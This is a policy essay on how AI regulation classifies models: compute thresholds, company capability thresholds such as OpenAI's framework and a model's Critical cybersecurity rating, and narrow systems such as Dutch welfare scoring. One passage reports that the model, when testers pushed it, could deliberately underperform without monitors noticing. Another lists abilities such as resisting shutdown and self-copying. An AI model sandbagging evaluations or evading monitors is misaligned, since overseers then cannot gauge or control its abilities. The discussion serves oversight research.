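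The additional training happens after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pre-training compute. They argued that the scaling laws describe pre-training, that later training usually adds only about 1% to the total, and that developers repeat it too often for anyone to keep recounting. This advice is now outdated. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, as on pre-training. Heim and Koessler's rule would leave about half of Grok 4's training compute uncounted. The EU's rule covers both stages.

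Operations in later training can have a much larger effect than the same number in pre-training, so counting all of them doesn't solve the problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. This matters most when another company does the later training. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the company could use up to 10^25 FLOP without exceeding that threshold, and a small part of that might be enough to make the model much more capable.

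Distillation further weakens the link between compute and capability. DeepSeek built its distilled 14-billion-parameter model, which outscored Llama 3.1 405B on generality, from a model that Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens. The formula therefore puts its training compute at about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of Llama's. The larger model that supplied the answers it learned from had used more compute, but under the Commission's guidelines DeepSeek wouldn't have to count that model's training. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, with a separate provision for models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

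Developers and users can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Aguirre's upper estimate is that o3 would use 10^25 FLOP to answer a thousand visual puzzle questions, which equals the EU's threshold for training an entire model. Training compute doesn't include this later computing, so the same model can be much more capable for a rich user than for a poor one while staying in the same tier.

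### Hooker's critique and the defence of a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two before. She also noted that no model then in use exceeded the 10^26 threshold in the US executive order. To her, this showed that the government was focused on hypothetical future models instead of the harms existing ones were causing.

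Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises real problems but misunderstands what the thresholds are for. They think a threshold should only pick out the models that deserve a closer look. The developer would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. A regulator could require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler also think most AI regulation shouldn't depend on compute at all, so other rules would still cover harms from small, widely used systems.

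This is a good answer to the complaint that many high-compute models are harmless, since including one only leads to some unnecessary testing. It is a weaker answer for dangerous low-compute models. Someone examines every model that a first filter selects and can correct the false alarms, but nobody examines the models it misses. Dangerous low-compute models will become more common as training becomes more efficient. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk, but it first needs a reason to suspect that model. Heim and Koessler's defence therefore works best for a low threshold with light duties, and it provides little support for keeping 10^26 for years.

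Hooker's objection applies more strongly to the Sanders–Casar pause than to the EU's rules. As Landes describes it, the pause would use compute as a hard ceiling, with no test of whether a particular model is dangerous. Developers could keep improving their methods below the ceiling, so the pause would slow them down but capability would still rise. If efficiency rose threefold a year and the pause lasted three years, a training run just under 10^25 FLOP at the end would be about as productive as one of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

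### Possible replacements

Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that moves automatically to cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, which would keep a regulator's workload steady. But applying it requires knowing the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. Older models would also drop out without having become safer, as they would under a benchmark cut-off that rises with the best models.

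Another option is effective compute, which multiplies the number of operations by the gain in efficiency since a base year. This corrects for drift in principle, but a regulator would need to know the rate of improvement. Two experts using opposite ends of Ho and colleagues' range could differ by a factor of 25 in their estimates for a model trained three years after the base year. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than plain compute but much harder to measure.

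*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of individual models, using a trigger such as a company's spending on AI research. A developer then couldn't escape regulation by distilling its models or moving compute from pre-training to later stages, because its total spending would hardly change. California's SB 53 similarly reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such triggers would miss a small company that spends little to turn someone else's published model into something dangerous.

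Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests, to identify the most capable models, or with the number of users, to identify the most widely used. The first combination could be fairly cheap. At Hobbhahn and colleagues' limits of about $1,000 and three days' work per test, running four tests on all 327 models that Epoch listed as certainly or possibly at the 10^23 threshold in 2025 would cost at most $1.3 million, plus about 18 years of one person's work. A regulator could manage that with a modest team, and the tests would identify small models that do unusually well for their compute. But they would identify the dangerous ones only if the regulator chose the right tests, since a multiple-choice science exam can't show whether a model can break into a network.

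## Thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities

The main refinement of capability-based regulation is to set thresholds for a few dangerous abilities instead of asking how strong a model is overall. A regulator worried about models breaking into computer systems, for example, can test for that ability directly and let the result decide which safeguards a model needs. A mediocre general model that was good at designing biological viruses would cross a threshold, but a chess engine never would, however well it played.

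Several AI companies already use such thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

### One threshold, from harm to safeguards

The High threshold for biology and chemistry shows how the method works.

1. Name the harm. OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Here the harm is a terrorist attack with a known biological or chemical weapon.
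2. Describe how it would come about. A group without much expertise uses a model to fill the gaps. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests for help at five stages, from the idea through acquiring and growing the agent to releasing it.
3. State the ability that would enable it. The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning people with only a basic technical background, so that they can create a known threat. The comparison is with the tools available in 2021.
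4. Test for it. Automated tests come first, each with a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a warning sign. If the results are unclear, the company can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by outside experts.
5. Apply the safeguards. A model at this level needs strong security during development, so that nobody steals it, and protection against misuse before release.

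The 2021 baseline matters because small increases in risk compound. Suppose each new model makes a novice 10% more likely to succeed than the model before it did. After ten releases, the novice is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed. A comparison with 2021 would show that total increase, but a comparison with the previous model would show only the latest 10%.

OpenAI tries to measure the most that an attacker could get out of a model. It tests a version that rarely refuses, with the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound because someone may later find a better technique. The gap between models' scores on written biology questions and Hong and colleagues' laboratory results suggests that the choice of test still matters a great deal.

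### High, Critical and the other companies' policies

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with suitable equipment, makes a biological threat from start to finish without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction |
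| Self-improvement | Is worth as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Is a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

In OpenAI's 2025 framework, High capabilities make existing dangers worse, while Critical ones create unprecedented dangers. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with High capabilities. For a model with Critical capabilities, it also needs safeguards during development, and the framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

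OpenAI sets thresholds for a field only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to harm and a way to measure the ability, and the harm must be severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI lists some other abilities for further research, including a model's ability to survive, copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown, which is close to what people fear most from superintelligence. If a model turned out to have this ability, OpenAI's listed response is to move it into the group that gets thresholds, which the company would still have to write.

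Anthropic and Google DeepMind have policies broadly similar to OpenAI's. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) write that all three companies define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and release controls. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues reported that Anthropic's policy tied particular abilities to particular safety measures, and that Google DeepMind used "risk models", which trace how an ability could lead to harm. OpenAI says it partly modelled its paired capabilities and safeguards reports on Anthropic's. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so older descriptions may not match its present thresholds.

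The three policies cover mostly the same dangers, but they don't share a scale for rating them. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) points to a lack of common standards among them. A regulator therefore can't assume that if one company rates a model as dangerous, another would give it an equivalent rating.

### GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time in 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of tests it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Without waiting for confirmation, it moved Astra into more isolated environments, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and paused any internal work that didn't meet the new security rules.

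OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives some idea of how much time and computing power such precautions take. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, and was still holding back its largest planned run. Monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. If the monitoring system raised a top-priority alarm and staff couldn't show within 30 minutes that it was false, they were expected to stop the work.

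OpenAI published the formal rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tried it on 20 newer ones in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests run by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a well-protected operating system.

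This is strong evidence, but it doesn't clearly meet the wording of the threshold. The first Critical condition refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover a browser and an operating system. Astra also failed most of the medium and hard challenges in Irregular's tests, which could have supported a lower rating. OpenAI's framework lets the company judge the evidence as a whole, and here the company seems to have judged cautiously.

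The Critical rating did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra two days later, but the company limited the model's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. In November it did much the same with a specialised model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only vetted customers could use the model, and that OpenAI said it had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. The same ability helps the people who have to fix those flaws, which is a good reason to restrict access to the model instead of prohibiting it.

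The safeguards on the public version have improved, but they are far from perfect. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure should be lower because OpenAI has other safeguards, including filters and account monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these additional safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

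### What kind of precaution this was

"Cannot rule out" is a precautionary default. OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical until it had evidence one way or the other, and the stricter controls began 25 days before the formal rating. It had already done something similar one level down. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December 2025 that the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk. In Astra's case, OpenAI itself decided when the presumption applied and whether the evidence rebutted it. A legislator who wanted a rebuttable presumption could copy this rule but give both decisions to a regulator.

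Astra warranted the precautions, at least by OpenAI's account. One case can't show how often the rule would delay a harmless model, but it does show that the delay can be short. Here it meant a few weeks of slower work, far less than the multi-billion-dollar delays that would make precaution hard to justify.

The case also exposed a weakness in the method, which is supposed to set safeguards in advance. In April 2025 OpenAI hadn't specified safeguards for Critical models, but expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When Astra reached it, the company was still working out the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, while smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before it announced the rating, OpenAI restarted the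 large training run it had held back.

OpenAI can argue that this followed the rule, because development had to stop only until it had specified new safeguards, and it did so quickly. But a company that writes safeguards while a valuable model is on hold has a strong reason to find them sufficient. By November, OpenAI had a more orderly procedure. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, and says that the company trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI was also holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

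### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, and a risk threshold by how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues propose that companies derive the first from the second by working out how a model could cause harm, then finding the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 200 people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The yearly chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.2%. Society decides that a model may raise this by at most 0.1 percentage points. If all 200 people can use the model, it can raise each person's chance to 1.5 in 100,000 without exceeding the limit, so the capability threshold is the ability to make an attacker one and a half times as likely to succeed. If safeguards keep 180 of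 them from getting any help, the model could make the other 20 six times as likely to succeed and stay within the limit.

The result depends on the assumed number of attackers. If there were 2,000 instead of 200, the model would be allowed to raise each person's chance by only a tenth as much. The tests would also have to be precise. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the plausible effect of AI on a typical laboratory task ranged from making success less likely to more than doubling its chances. A single task isn't a whole attack, but a regulator couldn't use a result like that to determine whether the model was above or below a threshold of 1.5.

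Koessler and colleagues criticise companies for asking mostly whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe and seldom how likely it is to. A threshold set this way can be too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model or society may have good defences. OpenAI's framework still has this gap. It puts numbers on severe harm but not on the probability of harm that OpenAI will accept, and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. People who agree on every test result for Astra could therefore still disagree about whether OpenAI should have released it.

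Risk thresholds would also let a regulator treat different hazards consistently, because expected deaths from a virus and from an attack on a power grid are measured in the same unit. With separate capability thresholds, nobody knows whether a High rating in biology is as dangerous as a High rating in cybersecurity. Setting a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

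The risk estimates are poor, and a developer has a reason to make them low. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. It recommends a margin of safety, as do Caputo and colleagues.

Many industries use two risk thresholds. An activity above the upper one is unacceptable. Between the two, a company has to keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. OpenAI's framework also has two thresholds, High and Critical, but a company can release a model at either level if its safeguards are good enough. The framework sets no upper limit on capability above which a company would have to abandon a model.

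### Adding safety tests to capability scores

Vanschoren's study for the Joint Research Centre proposes a "dual trigger" for deciding which models the EU AI Act classes as having systemic risk. The trigger would be based on general capability and on safety benchmarks, which test for particular harmful abilities and tendencies.

Testing would happen in two stages to save money. Every general-purpose model would take a fairly cheap set of capability tests, along with quick checks for harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that scored below the threshold and showed no warning signs would normally need no further tests. Models that scored above it, and any intended for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis, would then take more expensive tests for cyberattacks, weapons and similar dangers.

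The proposal leaves open whether a model must meet both triggers or only one. If it must meet both, a very capable model that passes its safety tests avoids the extra duties, which is lenient when the tests are immature. If either is enough, the class covers every very capable model and weaker ones with a dangerous skill. The second reading fits Vanschoren's argument better, because he stresses that a model can be dangerous without being among the most advanced. It also fits the Act, under which high-impact capabilities are already enough.

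Even then, the two stages would miss some models the second trigger is meant to find. The capability screen would miss a small model that has poor general scores but real skill in virology, and the quick checks don't cover biology. Unless its developer said it was for a sensitive field, nobody would test it for weapons capabilities. A regulator could fix this by adding a short test for each major hazard to the first stage.

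Vanschoren says that safety benchmarks for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. For loss of control he cites METR's time horizon, which doesn't measure whether an agent would escape supervision. Ren and colleagues found that many safety tests mostly track general capability, so a trigger based on one of those tests would add very little to a trigger based on general capability.

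### Hazards that aren't on the list

Thresholds for dangerous capabilities are tied more closely to actual harm than thresholds for training compute or average scores, and they exempt most harmless models. But even a large hazard gets no threshold unless somebody foresees it and, under OpenAI's conditions, can also measure it.

A developer's safety framework can stop covering a hazard the developer foresaw, as happened with persuasion at OpenAI. Its original framework had a Critical level for content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief, but the 2025 version removed the category. OpenAI argued that the problem mostly needs societal solutions and doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, and it now relies on usage rules and on investigating misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to respond but doesn't think this excuses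 the company. Since then, AI models have out-argued elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and the framework has no threshold for that ability.

OpenAI's decision is more defensible than it first looks, because the persuasive effects in those experiments had mostly faded within months and it is hard to see how a persuasive chatbot would cause thousands of deaths. But a definition focused on sudden or irreparable catastrophes will exclude slow harms. Raman and colleagues say that company policies in general leave out such slow harms, including large-scale discrimination and the decline of democratic norms. Those harms depend heavily on where people use AI, so rules about use may address them better.

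### Who tests, and who can move the line

A developer knows its model best and can test it before anyone else, but it also loses money if the model crosses a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The company chooses whether to have outside evaluation. Toh and Jain note that self-assessment is fast but "lacks independent verification", and they want an independent body to certify the results. AISI and others tested Astra, so independent testing is feasible, at least when the developer cooperates.

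A model could also stay below a threshold by hiding an ability during testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI has seen this mainly under instruction and considers Astra better behaved than Sol overall. When a model can hide an ability, OpenAI's framework recommends assuming the worst plausible score, which again means treating the model as dangerous by default.

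A company can also change its own thresholds. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had promised not to release any model rated above "medium" risk. The 2025 revision lets OpenAI release High models with safeguards. It also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model without them, provided OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

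The rules need some revision over time, because nobody could have written good ones for Astra in 2023. But the company bound by the rules also decides when to revise them, often under pressure from competitors. A law could keep most of the advantages by specifying the dangerous abilities and the minimum safeguards and leaving the tests to technical bodies. Koessler and colleagues go further and argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears it.

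### Whether superintelligence would cross every threshold

A separate legal class for superintelligence might be redundant if a superintelligence would cross all these thresholds. It probably would cross them in OpenAI's three fields. An AI that clearly exceeded the best virologists and security researchers should be able to design a new pathogen and break into well-protected systems. The Critical level for self-improvement includes a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is close to a definition of superintelligence.

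A superintelligence might not cross every threshold. It need not exceed people at every task, and a developer might keep it from learning virology by removing the subject from the training data. A system that only answered questions might not count as an agent. But such systems would be unusual, and it is hard to imagine a superintelligence that crossed none of the thresholds.

The specific thresholds also apply much earlier than a superintelligence class would. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity while well below superintelligence on any demanding definition. A regulator relying only on that class would have had no reason to act on Astra, and would have had to answer a vague question about general ability when a narrower one about software flaws was enough.

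A separate class could add protection against dangers that nobody has listed. Each threshold leads to safeguards against one kind of harm, so a system that crossed all three would have safeguards only against pathogens, cyberattacks and runaway research. A superintelligence might find some other way to cause a catastrophe, and that ability is the main reason to worry about it. Legislators could cover this risk without defining superintelligence by adding general duties for any model that reaches the Critical level in two or more fields. Unusual strength in unrelated fields is reasonable evidence that a model may also be dangerous in fields that nobody has tested.

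## Narrow systems that capability tiers misplace

Critics of capability tiers argue that the tiers misplace narrow systems in two ways. A rule that applies only to AI with some unusual strength can't cover a program that does serious harm without being strong at anything, and it may cover one that is extremely good at something harmless.

Caputo and colleagues propose basing tiers on expected harm. By that standard, a system is in the wrong tier if its duties are badly out of proportion to the harm expected from it. This table sorts five examples by generality and harm and gives each one's probable tier under the Future of Life Institute's scheme, which counts how many of three traits (autonomy, generality and intelligence) are strong in a system.

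| | Low harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Superhuman chess engine: RT1, too high | Welfare-scoring model: RT0, too low. Software that can design toxic molecules: RT1, probably too low |
| General | Recipe website built on an advanced model: up to RT3, too high | Agent that breaks into companies' networks: RT3, about right |

RT0 imposes no duties, and RT1 requires only a safety audit before release. The molecule-design software could cause harm, while welfare scoring has already been part of a national scandal.

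### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and settles the amount later, so a family that loses its entitlement may have to return everything it received. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authorities stopped benefits and demanded full repayment over a missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own share. Families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

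Of the 69,000 people who applied for compensation, the government has recognised more than 43,000 as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). They received a little over €40,000 each on average, or more than €1.7 billion altogether. But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports, based on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, that the finance ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who weren't victims, which would leave at most about 23,000 who were.

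From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authorities used a risk classification model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits officials should check by hand. It gave each application points for several dozen factors, and every month officials reviewed the applications with the highest totals. The factors were simple. *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, an official list, includes the distance from the applicant's home to the daycare centre, the number of times the applicant had moved and the number of people registered at the address.

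The model also considered whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, a practice the Dutch data protection authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Foreign nationality raised the score but could never lead to selection by itself. According to Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), a letter to parliament from the state secretary for finance, the model selected a disproportionate number of single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality.

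### How much the model contributed

The model was involved in only a small part of the affair. According to the government analysis *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the model selected 20,022 childcare benefit claimants between 2014 and 2019. The government later recognised 4,451 of them as victims, some only provisionally, which is about a tenth of all recognised victims. Many of the others came under suspicion in other ways. Amnesty International reports that after a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

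The model's real share could be higher. The analysis leaves out 2013 because the records are incomplete, and officials also passed the risk scores to other investigations. The accountancy firm PwC later found that this sharing hadn't led directly to cuts or stopped benefits.

Officials stopped the benefit in 39% of the childcare files the model selected and cut it in another 24%. These high rates may mean only that the model had learned which families officials tended to penalise, not that it was good at finding mistakes. The tax authorities had built it from earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and officials applied the rules so strictly that a missing document could count as a mistake. In 6,699 of the 10,181 childcare files where the benefit stopped, officials had asked for documents and never sent a reminder.

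The benefits agency later examined whether officials were harsher towards people the model had selected than towards people selected in other ways. Its study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), found no sign of this. When parents hadn't fully answered a request for documents, officials sent a reminder in 32% of the childcare cases the model had selected and 7% of the comparison cases. The agency was investigating itself, although two outside professors checked the design and results. The study also didn't examine whether the model had selected the right people.

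The severity therefore came mostly from the rules and the officials who applied them, while the model affected which families faced them. An equally harsh office without a model would also have hurt many families, but probably not the same ones.

Even a limited share of such a large harm is serious, and no test of the model's capability would have revealed that harm. The model did one narrow task without any special skill, and officials made every decision about benefits. It would get no strong marks under the institute's count and would fall in RT0. Its low autonomy did little to protect the families, because the officials didn't know why the model had given an application a high score.

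The count would even discourage improvement. If the tax authorities had made the model as good as an experienced investigator, it would have become strong in intelligence and moved to RT1, where it would need an audit that the less accurate version would not.

### Fraud scoring in Denmark

Amnesty International has made similar complaints about Denmark. Fortune (2024) reports its findings on "Model Abroad", an algorithm that uses nationality to look for benefit recipients who have moved abroad without telling the authorities. According to Amnesty, 90% of the cases opened because of the algorithm turned out not to be fraud. Amnesty also says that another algorithm, "Really Single", may unfairly target people with unusual family arrangements (Digital Watch, *Amnesty International raises alarm over AI-driven discrimination in Danish welfare system*).

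The 90% figure alone doesn't show that Model Abroad is a bad tool. If one recipient in 1,000 had secretly moved away, and one in ten of the people an algorithm flagged had done so, checking a flagged person would be 100 times as likely to find a real case as checking someone at random. The harm depends mostly on what happens to the nine people flagged wrongly. A letter asking them to confirm their address is a nuisance, but months without benefits could make them lose their homes. The Danish figure is weaker evidence of grave harm than the Dutch affair, but it shows how many innocent people a simple algorithm can put under suspicion.

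Data-driven fraud profiling is still controversial. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to the practice because of the risk of discrimination.

### Biology and chemistry design tools

Design tools for biology and chemistry can be extremely capable in one dangerous field, yet the institute's count gives them only one mark for it. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues used a drug company's design software to look for toxic molecules instead of medicines. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 that it rated as sufficiently toxic, including known chemical weapons and some apparently new compounds. The researchers didn't make any of them, so nobody knows how accurate the ratings were. An attacker would also need materials and laboratory skill that the software doesn't supply.

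Newer tools can design more complicated things, such as whole genomes. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of the about 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses. These viruses don't infect people, and the researchers used a well-studied natural virus as a template, so designing a dangerous human virus could be much harder.

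AI design tools can also weaken the screening of DNA orders, one of the defences that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. This was a computer study, so it doesn't show how many of the missed proteins would have been harmful.

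In March 2025, the US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that AI tools could help design toxins but couldn't design a new virus from scratch. The results King and colleagues published six months later suggest that such assessments can go out of date quickly, though they don't refute this one, because the team started from a natural virus.

Urbina and colleagues' software would probably be in RT1 with the chess engine. The audit might well reveal the danger, because auditors have to try to make the system misbehave. But the audit applies only to deployment, so a company that used the software only in its own laboratory might argue that it had never deployed it.

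A threshold for help with chemical weapons would classify the software better than a count of general traits does. However, OpenAI's framework and similar company policies cover only each company's own models, so someone would have to require makers of specialised tools to run the tests too.

### Harmless systems with heavy duties

Stockfish, a free chess program, plays better than any human, so it is strong in intelligence under the institute's test. It isn't general, and Aguirre describes systems that can beat any human at Go as narrow. One strong rating is enough to put Stockfish in RT1, so national authorities would have to audit it wherever people can use it. It is unclear what the auditors would look for, since the program outputs only chess moves and evaluations of positions.

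The institute says its tiers avoid overly onerous requirements for relatively low-risk, narrow systems. One audit might be a small burden for a large company, but the volunteers who develop Stockfish and give it away might have to deal with dozens of national authorities. An official might also count playing a long game as a sign of strong autonomy, as with MuZero. Stockfish would then move to RT2, and its volunteers would have to estimate its risk of major harm.

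Placing a harmless system in too high a tier usually does less damage than placing a harmful one too low. If 1,000 harmless narrow programs each needed a €50,000 audit, the total would be €50 million. Average compensation of €40,000 for the 4,451 recognised Dutch victims whom the model selected comes to about €180 million, and no payment fully makes up for losing a home. This suggests that a legislator should worry more about the welfare models, though it doesn't justify auditing chess programs.

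The recipe website is a harder case. Suppose it uses GPT-6 Astra to label recipes as soups, salads or desserts. If visitors can type anything and read the reply, they may be able to use many of Astra's other abilities, as players did with GPT-3 in AI Dungeon. If they can submit only a recipe and see only one of the three labels, they can do almost nothing harmful with the website.

Astra is the same model in both cases, and it reasonably keeps its high tier because other customers can use it for other things. But imposing the same duties on the website would be a mistake. The institute's table doesn't separate AI models from the products built on them, so read literally, it would require the website's owner to provide a mathematical proof of safety for a recipe sorter. If 10,000 companies built similar products on Astra, regulators would receive 10,000 proofs, all largely about the same model.

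### What incident databases can show

Existing records of past harm are a poor guide to whether narrow or general AI systems are more dangerous. The AI Incident Database draws largely on press reports, and the OECD's incident monitor is based on news articles. Neither was designed to compare narrow with general systems. Researchers could sort the entries by hand, but the totals could easily be misleading because journalists report some kinds of harm far more often than others.

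Suppose narrow systems cause 1,000 incidents in a year and general systems cause 300. If journalists report 5% of the incidents with narrow systems and 50% of those with general systems, the database will contain 50 of the former and 150 of the latter. General systems will appear to have caused three times as many incidents as narrow ones, when they caused less than a third as many.

Harms from narrow systems are probably noticed less often than harms from chatbots. A user sees a chatbot's shocking answer immediately and can post it online, but a family whose benefit stops may never learn that a model selected its file. The Dutch model came into use in 2013, but the scandal reached the public only in 2018, and Amnesty International says that journalists, politicians and parents couldn't get meaningful information about how the model worked.

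Databases can also count the whole Dutch affair as one incident, the same as a single embarrassing chatbot reply. Counting victims would be better, but researchers would still have to decide how many of the 43,000 recognised victims to attribute to the model. They could count the 4,451 it selected, or fewer, since officials might have stopped some of those families' benefits anyway.

Incident databases record only harms that have already happened. The argument for capability tiers is largely about rare and irreversible harms, so a few years without one is weak evidence about the risk. Incident records can therefore show that narrow systems need rules without showing that highly capable general systems can be left unregulated.

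### How legislators could correct the errors

Supporters of capability tiers can accept most of these examples and still defend the tiers if other rules correct the mistakes. The table shows which mistakes each of four possible changes would correct. The table also includes a chatbot of modest ability that tens of millions of people use, because a tier based only on capability would also place it low.

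| Change | Welfare scoring | Biology and chemistry tools | Popular chatbot | Chess engine | Recipe website |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep use-based rules as well | Yes | Mostly no | Mostly no | No | No |
| Set a lower compute threshold for biology | No | Large biological models only | No | No | No |
| Add a threshold for reach | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Let developers rebut the tier | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

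Keeping use-based rules is the most important change. Most supporters of capability tiers want to add them to existing law, so that each system falls under the higher of its use tier and its capability tier. This is the weak form of their claim. Welfare scoring then stays high-risk, so the Dutch example counts only against the strong form, in which capability tiers replace use-based rules.

Use-based rules still need enforcement, and putting a system in the correct tier doesn't help much if nobody outside the office using it knows how it works. The Dutch tax authorities started using the model more than seven years before the data protection authority ruled against the use of nationality.

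Use-based rules also miss most biology and chemistry tools, since molecule design isn't among the eight sensitive areas in Annex III of the EU AI Act. Assigning a system the higher of its capability and use tiers can't lower its capability tier, so the chess engine would still require an audit.

A lower compute threshold would cover some of the biology tools. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold. The largest version of Evo 2, a model of DNA, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, its training compute was about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 22 times the biological threshold but far below the general one.

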